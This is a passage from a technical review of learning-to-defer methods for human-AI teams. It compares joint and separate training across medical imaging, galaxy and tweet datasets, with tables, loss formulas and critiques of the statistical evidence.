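Wilder and colleagues report that all the differences between fixed and joint training on Galaxy Zoo were statistically significant (p < 0.001). On CAMELYON16, the same was true for the classifier-and-rejector systems, but some of the differences for the value-of-information systems were not significant. In two of the CAMELYON16 settings, they describe even the largest such difference as only approaching significance (p < 0.15). With 127 slides, a single slide changes accuracy by 0.8 points.

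Their main conclusion is that joint training helps most when the classifier is limited, as the theory predicts. On Galaxy Zoo, the average reduction for the value-of-information systems fell from 39% with one layer to 9% with two. On CAMELYON16, two-layer classifier-and-rejector systems gained up to 15% from joint training when they had 20 hidden units and nothing when they had 50.

The pattern is fairly consistent on the slides but less so on Galaxy Zoo, the larger test. For classifier-and-rejector systems there, joint training cut the loss by 10–15% with one layer but by 29% with two, which is the opposite of the pattern. Doubling the hidden units of the two-layer value-of-information system from 50 to 100 also made almost no difference on the same data.

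Wilder and colleagues also conclude that joint training helps more when some errors are worse than others, since the system must then prioritize which ones to avoid. The clearest support comes from the two-layer classifier-and-rejector systems on CAMELYON16. Joint and fixed training performed equally well when all errors counted equally, but joint training was up to 10% better when missed cancers counted double.

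The evidence from the value-of-information systems is weaker. Unequal costs raised the average reduction only from 4.5% to 5.1% with one layer and from 1.8% to 1.9% with 20 hidden units. The jump from 0.03% to 1.7% with 50 units depends on the figure that may be a misprint. The text also gives a reduction of up to 4.8% for what appear to be the 50-unit systems. The table lists that number under the 20-unit systems and shows a maximum of 2.28% for 50 units.

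### Did the classifier adapt to people?

A lower loss could come from a better rejector alone, so Wilder and colleagues looked at where the errors occurred. On Galaxy Zoo, the jointly trained system queried people more often about the classes that were hard for the machine and less often about the easiest class, which contains over 70% of the galaxies. On one of the hard classes, the jointly trained model had a higher error rate than the fixed model when used alone, but a lower one when used with people.

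More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing just 10% of the slides, and two features of the heat map were enough to identify that group. The fixed model had an error rate of 0.29 there, while the jointly trained model made no errors. In exchange, the jointly trained model made more errors on another group of slides, where the pathologists were almost perfect.

This is what team-optimized training is meant to do, but the example is tiny. Ten percent of 127 slides is about 13, so the improvement amounts to roughly four slides. Wilder and colleagues also found the group by searching the human errors for a pattern, which makes a striking result more likely. The total loss fell by only 2%, which is equivalent to less than half a slide at a loss of about 0.15, a typical value in their graphs for this task.

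### Vote shares as human probabilities

Okati and colleagues used all 24,783 tweets and a random 10,000 galaxies from a set of 61,577. They trained on 60% of each dataset, validated on 20% and tested on 20%. They treated the label with the most votes as the true label, and used the vote shares as the human's answer probabilities in both training and testing.

Their method sets a limit $b$ on the share of cases that people may answer and trains the classifier in rounds. In each round, it compares the classifier's loss on every training case with the human's loss, which is minus the logarithm of the share of votes for the true label. It sets aside the cases where the human has the largest advantage, up to the limit, and trains the classifier only on the rest. After the last round, a second network is trained to predict from the inputs alone which cases were set aside, since neither the true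 label nor the votes are available for a new case.

They compared it with four other methods:

- Selective prediction, deferring as many cases as the limit allows.
- An ordinary classifier with a rejector trained in the same way as their own.
- The 2020 surrogate loss of Mozannar and Sontag.
- A method by Bansal and colleagues that adapts the classifier to the team but assumes that people are equally accurate on every case.

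The second of these is the most informative comparison because it differs from their method mainly in how the classifier was trained. They left out confidence comparison and also the method in Wilder and colleagues' paper, because they said that paper gave too little detail to reproduce it.

Across all limits, the method of Okati and colleagues achieved the lowest error on both collections, with a limit of 80% on the tweets and 60% on the galaxies. A moderation system that can send up to 80% of tweets to a person would save little labour, so the most accurate setting is not necessarily practical.

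When people were allowed to answer everything, the rejector sent them almost all of the tweets but not all of the galaxies. Okati and colleagues infer that people are more accurate than the classifier on every kind of tweet. The way they score people probably explains part of this result. About two thirds of the tweets had a unanimous vote, which gives the majority label a vote share of 100% and the human a loss of essentially zero. A classifier's loss is always above zero, so even a very good classifier can hardly ever beat the human on those tweets.

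A unanimous vote of three is weak evidence that nobody would disagree. If each coder has a 90% chance of choosing a given label, three coders will all choose it 73% of the time, even though a fourth would disagree one time in ten. Thirty coders would all choose it only 4% of the time, so this problem mostly affects the tweets. It affects testing as well as training, because the drawn human answer can never be wrong on a unanimous tweet.

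Okati and colleagues published their error rates only as curves. Palomba and colleagues later printed exact accuracies for both collections, using one drawn answer per item and a single test split. The table gives each method's accuracy in percent at its best coverage level.

| | Galaxy Zoo | Hate-speech tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 74.3 | 90.8 |
| Best team-optimized method | 85.3 | 93.0 |
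| Confidence comparison | 85.6 | 92.1 |
| Selective prediction | 85.4 | 92.8 |

Team-optimized training did 0.3 points worse than the better of the two separate methods on the galaxies and 0.2 points better on the tweets. These differences amount to six galaxies out of 2,000 and about ten tweets out of nearly 5,000, both well within sampling error. The method of Okati and colleagues was not the best team-optimized method on either collection, and it had also done poorly in the 2023 comparison by Mozannar and colleagues.

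The human scored low on the galaxies partly because the human was a single volunteer drawn at random, while the classifiers learned from the majority vote of 30 volunteers on each galaxy. The classifiers alone were right on about 84% of the galaxies, so most of the system's accuracy came from the classifier, and deferral added only about one percentage point.

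## Medical images read by identifiable clinicians

Medical image collections are closer to real use than collections of everyday photographs. Trained readers annotate the kind of image they see at work, and in some collections a panel of specialists sets the true label. Several files also record which reader gave each answer, so a system can learn where a particular clinician tends to make mistakes.

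These collections are small because each image takes several specialists' time. The 4,374 chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center needed about 13,000 readings, plus the panel's work, while crowd workers supplied over half a million answers for CIFAR-10H. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* points out that the usual training methods add to the workload by requiring every expert to annotate the whole training set.

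### X-rays, mouse bone and colon tissue

The NIH readings cover four findings, but deferral researchers mostly use one, airspace opacity, which is a hazy white area where fluid or something else has replaced the air in part of the lung. According to Hemmer and colleagues, 49.5% of the films show it, so the two possible answers are almost equally common.

MiceBone contains 7,240 microscope images of collagen fibres. Annotators decide whether the fibres in an image run in similar directions, run in different directions, or can't be judged because of noise or background. Liu and colleagues report that 79 professional annotators worked on the collection and that eight of them labelled every image. They also write that each image has at most five annotations, which is impossible if eight people labelled them all. The annotators are identifiable, but the task is not a diagnosis. The collection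 has no panel label, so researchers use the majority vote instead.

Chaoyang contains 6,160 patches from slides of colon tissue, collected at a hospital in China. Three pathologists labeled each patch as normal tissue, one of two kinds of growth (serrated or adenoma) or cancer (adenocarcinoma). Zhang, Wells and Carneiro (2023), in *Learning to Complement with Multiple Humans (LECOMH)*, explain that the original test set included only patches on which all three agreed. If the agreed label is treated as correct, every pathologist scores 100% and a classifier can't improve on any of them. They therefore divided the patches into new training and test sets, keeping all patches from one slide in the same set. The pathologists disagreed on 31% of the new test patches and 18% of the new training patches.

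Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, report accuracies of 91%, 88% and 99% for three pathologists. The true label is the majority vote of the same three people, so 99% means only that the other two rarely outvoted the third pathologist. Each two-to-one vote has one dissenter, who is counted as wrong, so the three error rates should add up to the share of patches with a split vote. They add up to 22%, and the actual share is 21%. The third pathologist may be exceptionally good, but we can't tell from the votes alone.

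### Two radiologists and a classifier

Hemmer and colleagues trained a classifier together with an allocation network, which takes the place of the rejector and chooses among the classifier and two radiologists. For each film $x$, the allocation network gives the classifier a weight $w_0$ and the radiologists weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the three weights sum to one. If $c_k(x)$ is the classifier's probability for label $k$ and $m_j$ is radiologist $j$'s answer, the team's probability for that label is

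$$P_{\text{team}}(k\mid x)=w_0\,c_k(x)+\sum_{j=1}^{2} w_j\,\mathbf{1}\{m_j=k\}.$$

Training minimizes $-\log P_{\text{team}}(y\mid x)$, where $y$ is the panel's label. Suppose a film shows an opacity. The classifier has weight 0.2 and gives "opacity" a probability of 0.6, the first radiologist has weight 0.5 and sees the opacity, and the second has weight 0.3 and misses it. The team's probability for the true label is $0.12+0.5=0.62$. Training raises this probability by moving weight from the second radiologist to the first. When the system is used, only the member with the largest weight answers. Liu and colleagues note that later work proved this kind of loss inconsistent, so training may not find the ideal rule even with unlimited data.

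Each of the four pairs of radiologists had more than 800 films in common, which is a small number for training a deep network. Hemmer and colleagues took a network already trained on CheXpert X-rays, left it unchanged, and trained only small networks on its output. They divided the films into ten parts and rotated the parts' roles, using seven for training, two to decide when to stop training, and one for testing. They kept all films from one patient in the same part.

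They compared the full team with six alternatives:

- One classifier answering every film.
- A random one of the two radiologists.
- The more accurate radiologist answering every film.
- Both radiologists with an allocation network but no classifier.
- Three classifiers with an allocation network but no radiologist.
- An earlier method by Keswani and colleagues for deferring to several people.

The table gives accuracy in percent for the most informative of these. The weaker radiologist's accuracy is calculated from the result for a random choice between the two. The numbers in the first column are the radiologists' IDs.

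| Pair | Classifier alone | Weaker radiologist | Better radiologist | Both radiologists, no classifier | Keswani's method | Full team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 and 117 | 83.13 | 83.7 | 95.34 | 95.34 | 94.69 | 95.45 |
| 357 and 121 | 84.70 | 87.1 | 91.01 | 91.08 | 90.14 | 91.72 |
| 249 and 124 | 84.59 | 88.1 | 88.84 | 88.33 | 88.69 | 90.36 |
| 249 and 296 | 83.63 | 83.1 | 91.31 | 91.29 | 90.92 | 91.51 |

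The full team beat the better radiologist by 0.11 to 1.52 points, with an average of 0.6. Its lead was largest for the pair with nearly equal accuracy and smallest for the pair with the widest accuracy gap. When one clinician is much better than the other clinicians and the classifier, always deferring to that clinician is already close to the best policy.

On 800 films, these leads amount to between one and twelve films. Hemmer and colleagues report standard errors of at most 0.15 points for the full team, but those appear to reflect only variation between repeated training runs. The small number of films adds more uncertainty. If the team and the better radiologist differ in correctness on 5% of the films, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is $\sqrt{0.05/800}$, or 0.8 points. Only the largest lead is close to twice that.

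With simulated experts, the same method beat the best expert by an average of about 8% on tweets and 20% on CIFAR-100. The researchers had designed those experts to be stronger on particular dialects or classes. Hemmer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knew beforehand whether the radiologists' errors would correlate with any visible feature of the films.

In the main comparison, adding a classifier to two radiologists gained between 0.1 and 2.0 points. None of the figures above measures the gain from team-optimized training, because the comparison includes no system with a separately trained classifier and a deferral rule. It also includes no team with a single radiologist.

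The classifier adapted to the clinicians it was teamed with. For the team with clinicians 357 and 117, Hemmer and colleagues measured every member's accuracy on the films that the system assigned to each member.

| Films assigned to | Classifier | Radiologist 357 | Radiologist 117 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 97.73 | 78.93 | 96.43 |
| Radiologist 357 | 31.88 | 98.78 | 98.55 |
| Radiologist 117 | 61.69 | 79.90 | 94.67 |

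On the films it did not defer, the classifier was 1.3 points more accurate than radiologist 117. On the films it deferred to radiologist 357, it was right less than a third of the time, which is worse than random guessing. An ordinary classifier was right on 83% of all the films. If radiologist 357 were unavailable and the classifier had to read the deferred films, most of its answers would be wrong. Radiologist 117 could read them instead with almost no loss of accuracy, but the system would need to know who was available.

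### Learning a radiologist's weaknesses from few readings

A hospital that wants to train a deferral system for a new radiologist can't ask that radiologist to read thousands of old films. Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, report that a deferral system needs only a small number of expert answers per class to outperform both the model and the expert.

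*Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions* presents a three-step method and tests it on CIFAR-100 with simulated experts and on the NIH X-rays. First, a network learns from the true labels to turn each image into a set of features. A second model then uses those features to learn what the expert gets right and wrong. It trains on the few images the expert has answered and, through a semi-supervised component, on images the expert has never seen. Finally, this model generates artificial answers for the remaining images, and any deferral method can train on the real and artificial answers together.

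Mozannar and Sontag had already filled in missing human answers for CIFAR-10 in a similar way, but they started from 5,000 real answers. With very few readings, the second step has little data to use. A radiologist who is right 90% of the time makes about two mistakes in 20 films, too few to show much of a pattern. The system could still beat both the classifier and the radiologist by learning where the classifier is weak and treating the radiologist as equally reliable everywhere. Beating both therefore doesn't prove that the method has learned anything about the individual radiologist.

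### Retinal photographs and a fixed classifier

Raghu and colleagues used doctors' individual grades to decide which retinal photographs to grade automatically. They studied diabetic retinopathy, in which high blood sugar damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye. Doctors grade it from 1 (no disease) to 5, and a patient with a grade of 3 or more needs to see a specialist. Most training photographs had one to three grades. A much smaller evaluation set had many grades per photograph, plus a final grade that several doctors agreed on after discussion.

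The classifier learned to predict the distribution of doctors' grades for each photograph. It referred a patient when the combined probability of grades 3 to 5 exceeded a threshold, which Raghu and colleagues set so that the classifier and the doctors referred the same number of patients. They did not retrain the classifier for the team, so their results show what a good division of work can achieve with separate training but include no team-optimized system for comparison.

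To divide the work, they trained two small additional networks. One predicted whether doctors would disagree with one another about a photograph, which served as a stand-in for the doctors' chance of error. The other predicted whether the classifier would disagree with the doctors. They then gave the classifier the photographs on which its predicted advantage over the doctors was largest. Disagreement is an imperfect stand-in for error, because a photograph that every doctor misreads in the same way is treated as easy.

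Automation also frees up doctors. If a clinic can afford $c$ grades per photograph and the classifier takes a share $\alpha$ of them, each remaining photograph can have

$$\frac{c}{1-\alpha}$$

grades. A clinic that could afford one grade per photograph could automate half of them and get a second opinion on all the rest. Raghu and colleagues simulated this by averaging randomly drawn grades. They tried different values of $\alpha$ on the evaluation photographs themselves, so their best error rate, roughly 3.5%, is probably slightly optimistic.

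The doctors were less likely to err than the classifier on only about 5% of the photographs. The classifier made no errors on a large share of the others. Ranking the photographs by the classifier's uncertainty identified an error-free group containing 35% of them, and ranking with the two additional networks raised this to 44%. A clinic that considers a machine's error far worse than a doctor's could still automate this group. But even zero errors in 500 photographs would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%.

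When Raghu and colleagues ranked the photographs by actual error rates instead of predicted ones, the results were considerably better. A better rejector could therefore provide much of the remaining improvement, with no change to the classifier. But the study treats doctors as interchangeable, so it doesn't show how much a system could improve by using the identity of the doctor on duty.

### Setting the coverage during training

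A hospital usually knows how many images its specialists can read. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues argue that most deferral systems handle this limit badly. Researchers typically train a system without the limit, rank all the test cases by deferral score, and then move the threshold until the classifier answers the desired share of cases, called the coverage. A hospital can't rank next month's patients in advance. The curve produced by moving the threshold also depends on how the system was trained. On Chaoyang, the same method produced quite different curves after training for 20% and 60% coverage.

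Their own method sets the coverage during training. It has a classifier, a gating network and a third network that can merge the classifier's prediction with one expert's answer. With $M$ experts, the gating network chooses among $2M+1$ options: the classifier alone, any one expert alone, or the classifier merged with any one expert. Training minimizes the average loss of these options, weighted by the gating network's probabilities, plus the penalty

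$$\beta\left[\max\!\left(0,\;\varepsilon-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_{AI}(x_i)\right)\right]^2 .$$

Here $g_{AI}(x_i)$ is the probability of letting the classifier answer case $i$ alone, $N$ is the number of cases and $\varepsilon$ is the target coverage. If specialists can read 40% of the images, $\varepsilon$ is 0.6. The penalty is zero once the average probability reaches the target, and $\beta$ changes between training steps to make the penalty stricter.

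The formula controls an average probability, which can differ from the share of cases that the classifier answers. If the gating network gave the classifier a probability of 0.6 on every image, the average would be 0.6, but the classifier would always be the most probable choice and coverage would be 100%. The method therefore works best when the gating network's choices are close to certain. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues' examples include both near-certain choices and one of 0.59 against 0.40.

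They compared it with three methods for a single expert and two for several experts, all trained with the same penalty. For the single-expert methods, they drew one recorded answer at random for each image. The earlier preprint by Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gives exact scores. Each is the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which is roughly the average accuracy in percent as coverage goes from 0% to 100%. These are the results with real readers:

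| Collection | Best single-expert method | Best earlier multi-expert method | New method | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaoyang, two pathologists | 81.91 | 83.02 | 84.79 | 1.77 |
| Chaoyang, three pathologists | 84.07 | 87.93 | 88.91 | 0.98 |
| NIH, airspace opacity | 88.63 | 90.14 | 91.53 | 1.39 |
| MiceBone, eight annotators | 81.19 | 82.47 | 85.27 | 2.80 |

And these are the results with generated experts:

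| Collection | Best single-expert method | Best earlier multi-expert method | New method | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 77.60 | 81.17 | 88.88 | 7.71 |
| HAM10000 | 88.48 | 90.15 | 91.49 | 1.34 |
| Galaxy Zoo | 91.65 | 92.67 | 93.57 | 0.90 |

The new method led on every collection. Its largest lead by far was on CIFAR-100, where each generated expert labelled every image correctly in six or seven of the twenty groups of classes and mislabelled half of the images in the other groups. With real readers, the lead was one to three points.

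Who was on the team mattered more than the choice of method. Adding the 99% pathologist to the Chaoyang team raised the new method's score by 4.1 points and the best earlier method's by 4.9. Access to several readers also explains much of the gap between the two kinds of earlier method, since a system that can identify the best reader can avoid deferring to the others.

Part of the lead comes from merging answers rather than deferring. When Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues removed the merging options, the score on MiceBone fell from 85.27 to 84.05, still 1.6 points above the best earlier method. On Galaxy Zoo, the score fell to 92.37, slightly below the best earlier method.

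Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues also weakened the NIH results by scoring the test films by majority vote, as they did for Chaoyang and MiceBone, instead of using the panel labels, which are one of the collection's main advantages. With only three voters, a reader's own vote often helps to decide whether that reader was right. Hemmer and colleagues could not find three radiologists who had read enough of the same NIH films, so each of the three "experts" used in the method, who are right on about 89%, 94% and 80% of films, is presumably a column of the file filled in by several radiologists.

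The comparison doesn't measure a gain from team-optimized training either, because it includes neither confidence comparison nor selective prediction. Zhang, Wells and Carneiro tested both on Chaoyang, along with several team-optimized methods that defer to a single expert. Their classifier labeled 82% of patches correctly, fewer than the pathologists did, and they conclude that none of the single-expert methods could improve much on the human answers. They published the comparison only as curves, so the exact size of any gain can't be determined from it.

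### Medical tests without recorded readers

Medical image datasets don't always include clinicians' readings. The introduction to the 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues lists HAM10000, a collection of over 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, among its "real-world" datasets, but according to the paper's experiments section, the experts are programs. One program mislabels 5% of malignant lesions and 15% of benign ones, and the other has these rates reversed.

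These programs also seem to make the wrong kind of mistake. Their description refers to the recipe for CIFAR-100, where a wrong label always comes from the same group of classes as the right one. If the same holds for HAM10000, the simulated dermatologists confuse one type of malignant lesion with another but never call a malignant lesion benign, the mistake that would harm a patient most.

The table lists where the human answers come from in the main medical tests of deferral.

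| Test | Source of the human answers | Source of the true label |
|---|---|---|
| NIH X-rays, Hemmer and colleagues | Pairs of identified radiologists | Panel of radiologists |
| NIH X-rays, Zhang and colleagues | Recorded radiologists in three columns | Majority vote |
| Retinal photographs | Recorded doctors, drawn at random | Discussion among doctors |
| CAMELYON16 slides | Panel of pathologists under time pressure | Pathologist without a time limit |
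| Chaoyang, two or three experts | Recorded pathologists | Majority vote |
| Chaoyang, four to eight experts | Two recorded pathologists plus simulated ones | Majority vote |
| HAM10000 | Simulated experts | Dataset's own labels |
| CheXpert | Simulated experts | Dataset's own labels |

Liu and colleagues created the larger Chaoyang teams to study the effect of adding experts. They left out the 99% pathologist and simulated additional experts with the same settings as the remaining two, so six members of a team of eight are simulated.

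The simulated pathologists answer independently, which makes the enlarged team look stronger than a real one. Four independent experts who are each right 89% of the time would all be wrong on only about one patch in 7,000. Real pathologists would all be wrong on the same patch far more often. The results for two experts are evidence about recorded pathologists, but those for larger teams mostly reflect the simulation.

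### When few patients have the condition

Zhang and colleagues chose to study airspace opacity partly because about half of the NIH films show it, and they warn that their method needs roughly balanced training data. Many important findings are much rarer, such as pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around the lung and can make the lung collapse.

Suppose 3% of films show a pneumothorax. A classifier that always answers "no" is right 97% of the time and misses every patient who has one. A radiologist who detects 80% of these cases and correctly clears 97% of the other films has an accuracy of

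$$0.03\times 0.80+0.97\times 0.97\approx 96.5\%.$$

By system accuracy, the useless classifier beats the radiologist.

A better classifier would estimate the risk $p$ for each film, but the rule that maximizes accuracy would still leave many dangerous films to the classifier. If the classifier labels a film negative, it is right with probability $1-p$. The radiologist is right with probability $0.80p+0.97(1-p)$. Deferring is better only when $p$ is at least 3.6%, so the system would label every film below that level negative without a radiologist reading it. If a missed pneumothorax counted ten times as much as a false alarm, the cutoff would fall to about 0.4%. The weighting of errors can therefore change which patients' films a radiologist reads far more than the choice of surrogate loss can.

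Researchers can avoid being misled by accuracy if they report the share of sick patients that the system detects. Raghu and colleagues reported the F1 score alongside the error rate for a similar reason. This score combines the share of sick patients detected with the share of referrals that were correct, so a system that never refers anyone scores zero.

A better measure doesn't make up for having too few positive cases, though. At 3%, the whole NIH collection would contain about 131 positive films, and a pair of radiologists with 800 films in common would share about 24. If a system detected 80% of those 24, the standard error of that rate would be 8 percentage points. Each of the ten test parts would contain two or three positive films, and the seven training parts would contain about 17 in total. A radiologist who misses one pneumothorax in five would have missed three or four of those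 17, and a rejector would have to learn from those three or four films which cases the radiologist tends to miss.

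## The same methods on simulated experts and recorded annotators

Gains from different papers are hard to compare because the papers use different networks, baselines and amounts of data. A few papers, however, have run the same methods on both simulated experts and recorded annotators. In the broadest of these comparisons, team-optimized training gained more than four points on every task with simulated experts, but almost nothing on average with recorded annotators.

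### Seven methods on twelve tasks

Mozannar and colleagues trained seven methods on each dataset, using the same learning rate and number of training passes for each method. They used 70% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, and averaged the results over five random splits. Two of the methods were selective prediction and confidence comparison. The other five used the human's answers to train the classifier: the team's own realizable surrogate, the 2020 cross-entropy surrogate, the one-vs-all loss, the method of Okati and colleagues, and the mixture-of-experts loss that Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed in 2018.

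Three of the tasks have simulated experts. For two of them, Mozannar and colleagues generated random points and drew two random straight boundaries through them. One boundary separates a region for the classifier from a region for the human. The other determines the labels in the classifier's region, while labels in the human's region are set by coin toss, so no classifier can predict them. In the first task, the human is always right in the human's region and wrong on 30% of points in the classifier's region, so a linear classifier and a linear rejector can together get every point right. The second task adds noise that makes a perfect score impossible. The third uses CIFAR-10, a small three-layer network, and an expert who is always right on five classes and guesses on the others.

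The table shows system accuracy in percent for the realizable surrogate and the two separate methods. The last two columns are calculated from the other three.

| Task | Realizable surrogate | Selective prediction | Confidence comparison | Gain over selective prediction | Gain over confidence comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Simulated experts* | | | | | |
| Generated points, perfect score possible | 97.9 | 88.2 | 91.8 | +9.7 | +6.1 |
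| Generated points, perfect score impossible | 87.9 | 79.7 | 83.6 | +8.2 | +4.3 |
| CIFAR-10, expert perfect on five classes | 79.5 | 74.7 | 62.1 | +4.8 | +17.4 |
| *Recorded annotators* | | | | | |
| COMPAS | 67.0 | 67.8 | 67.7 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| CIFAR-10H | 96.9 | 96.6 | 96.8 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Hate-speech tweets | 92.4 | 92.6 | 92.1 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| ImageNet-16H, ω = 80 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 90.8 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
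| ImageNet-16H, ω = 95 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 86.8 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| ImageNet-16H, ω = 110 | 80.2 | 80.9 | 79.2 | −0.7 | +1.0 |
| ImageNet-16H, ω = 125 | 75.5 | 75.6 | 74.3 | −0.1 | +1.2 |
| NIH X-rays, pneumothorax | 97.6 | 97.2 | 97.8 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| NIH X-rays, airspace opacity | 91.3 | 89.9 | 90.5 | +1.4 | +0.8 |

On the three simulated tasks, the average gains over selective prediction and confidence comparison are

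$$\frac{9.7+8.2+4.8}{3}\approx 7.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{6.1+4.3+17.4}{3}\approx 9.3$$

points. On the nine recorded tasks, the gains add up to −0.5 and +2.6 points, which gives averages of about −0.1 and +0.3.

The average gain of 9.3 points over confidence comparison depends heavily on CIFAR-10, and falls to 5.2 without that row. On CIFAR-10, confidence comparison did 12.6 points worse than selective prediction, even though it uses more information about the expert. Its second network probably estimated the expert's accuracy badly. In the 2020 experiments, with the same kind of expert and a stronger network, confidence comparison was 0.9 points behind team-optimized training.

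A stricter test compares the realizable surrogate with whichever separate method did better on each task. The surrogate's average gain is 5.1 points with simulated experts and −0.2 points with recorded annotators. This comparison slightly favours separate training because the better method is chosen using the test results.

The nine recorded rows come from only five collections, so they are not all independent. The four ImageNet-16H rows use the same 1,200 photographs, and the two X-ray rows come from the same collection of films. Averaging within each collection first gives a mean gain of about 0.0 points over selective prediction (95% confidence interval about −0.9 to +0.8) and about +0.1 over confidence comparison (about −0.5 to +0.7). The intervals are based on the spread between the five collections. The recorded data therefore rule out an average gain close to those on the simulated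 tasks, but not a gain of half a point.

The pattern also holds for surrogates other than the realizable one. With simulated experts, the one-vs-all loss beat selective prediction by an average of 3.9 points and confidence comparison by 5.6, but with recorded annotators it trailed them by 0.4 and 0.1 points. The cross-entropy surrogate beat them by 2.6 and 4.3 points with simulated experts and trailed them by 1.1 and 0.8 with recorded annotators.

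A lack of room for improvement can't explain the whole difference either. On CIFAR-10H, the separate methods were wrong on fewer than 4% of photographs, so no method could gain much. But they were wrong on about a third of the COMPAS defendants and a quarter of the noisiest ImageNet-16H photographs. Selective prediction had about the same error rate on those photographs as on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert, where the realizable surrogate gained 4.8 points.

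Selective prediction, the simplest method, scored higher than the surrogate on five of the nine recorded tasks, although Mozannar and colleagues conclude that their surrogate matches or beats all the baselines on real-world data. Their practical advice does fit the results in the table. They recommend that developers try confidence comparison first because it is simple and often works well.

### A method that can turn itself off

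The realizable surrogate that Mozannar and colleagues tested on these tasks is a mixture of two losses:

$$-\alpha\log\big(p_y+\mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\,p_\perp\big)-(1-\alpha)\log \tilde p_y .$$

The first term is the surrogate, and the second is ordinary cross-entropy, where $\tilde p_y$ is the probability of the true label under a softmax over the labels, excluding "defer". The value of $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, and the threshold for deferring were chosen on validation data.

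They report that the system behaves like selective prediction when $\alpha$ is small. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the classifier adapts more to the human. Tuning $\alpha$ can therefore switch off most of the adaptation if it doesn't help on the validation data. We would expect a gain close to zero over selective prediction if the validation data offered little to adapt to. Such a gain doesn't show that full adaptation would have been harmless.

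The table also leaves out two of the four X-ray findings. On both, no method did better than the radiologist, and the realizable surrogate deferred on the films. Including them would probably have pulled the average gain even closer to zero. On pneumothorax, four of the seven methods have the same accuracy, 97.8%, which suggests that they too left nearly all the films to the radiologist.

### Why the method of Okati and colleagues fell behind

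Okati and colleagues' method had the lowest error in their own tests on tweets and galaxies. The later benchmark gave it single answers instead of vote shares, and there it did worse than both separate methods on eight of the nine tasks with recorded annotations.

If 45 of 50 people label a photograph correctly, the human's loss is $-\log 0.9\approx 0.105$. A classifier that gives the true label a probability of 0.95 has a lower loss, 0.051, so the photograph stays in its training set.

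Without vote shares, Mozannar and colleagues replaced both losses with a score of 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. If the human answered correctly, the classifier can at best tie. If ties don't count, the classifier trains only on cases the human got wrong, which on CIFAR-10H would be about 350 of the 7,000 training photographs.

Palomba and colleagues later used the same implementation, and their results are consistent with a classifier that had too little to learn from. On its own, the classifier correctly labeled 90.9% of CIFAR-10H photographs and 81.2% of tweets, compared with 93.9% and 87.8% for the classifier trained with the realizable surrogate. On both collections, the system was most accurate when it deferred every case to the human.

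The method also did worse than both separate methods on the generated points, where the simulated expert gives one answer per case, as in the human data. Its poor results therefore reflect the form of the human data and don't help explain the difference between simulated and recorded experts.

### What deferring adds and what training adds

Palomba and colleagues asked how much accuracy a system gains on the deferred cases because a human answers them. They treat deferral like a medical treatment and estimate its average effect on the cases that receive it. If $n_1$ of $n$ test cases go to the human, the estimate is

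$$\hat\tau=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\,\text{deferred}}\big(\mathbf{1}\{m_i=y_i\}-\mathbf{1}\{h(x_i)=y_i\}\big).$$

$\hat\tau$ is the human's accuracy on the deferred cases minus the accuracy the classifier would have had on them. Calculating it requires the classifier's answers to those cases, which a developer can usually obtain. Multiplying $\hat\tau$ by the deferred share $n_1/n$ gives how much more accurate the whole system is than its classifier alone.

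The table gives the estimated effect in percentage points for systems set to defer on about 10% of cases.

| Method | Generated points | CIFAR-10H | Hate-speech tweets | Galaxy Zoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realizable surrogate | 39.8 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 8.9 |
| Confidence comparison | 39.3 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 9.6 |
| Selective prediction | 34.5 | 32.0 | 25.5 | 10.5 |

The effects on photographs and tweets are large and statistically significant. With the realizable surrogate, handing a tenth of the CIFAR-10H photographs to the human raised system accuracy from 93.9% to 96.7%. None of the three effects on galaxies is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. When the system deferred on most galaxies, the effect was negative because the classifier was more accurate than a single volunteer.

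Deferring to people therefore helps on some recorded data, but separate training captures about as much of that benefit as joint training. In the same experiments, with each method at its most accurate level of coverage, the realizable surrogate beat confidence comparison by 2.4 points and selective prediction by 5.2 points on the generated data. On CIFAR-10H, the tweets and the galaxies, its average gains over the same two methods were 0.1 and 0.0 points, respectively. Palomba and colleagues used a single split of each dataset, but their results follow the same pattern as the larger benchmark.

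Deferring can also have a large effect because the classifier is poor. On the X-rays, the estimated effect for the asymmetric softmax was 89 points when the system was set to defer on 10% of films, compared with 18 to 35 points for most of the other methods. When the human read every film, its effect was 36 points, compared with about 3 for most of the others, so its classifier had failed to learn the task and must have been roughly 30 points less accurate than theirs.

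Palomba and colleagues also estimated the best X-ray system's effect separately for men and women. It reached 26 points for male patients at 80% coverage, while the effects for female patients were smaller and not statistically different from zero. They conclude that deferral benefits male patients but not female ones. However, at this coverage the system would defer on only about 175 test films in total, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit for women.

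### Systems that choose among several experts

The two 2026 papers compare training losses for systems with several experts. Neither reports a gain over ordinary separate training, but both use simulated and recorded experts, so readers can check whether differences between methods shrink on recorded data.

Montreuil and colleagues argue that labels and experts should not compete for shares of the same softmax. Their "decoupled" loss gives the labels their own softmax, with shares $p$, and gives each of the $J$ experts a separate estimate $u_j$ of the chance that the expert is right:

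$$-\log p_y-\frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big[t_j\log u_j+(1-t_j)\log(1-u_j)\big].$$

Here $t_j$ is 1 if expert $j$ answered correctly and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the expert estimates. The system compares the label probabilities and the expert estimates, and chooses the label or expert with the highest value.

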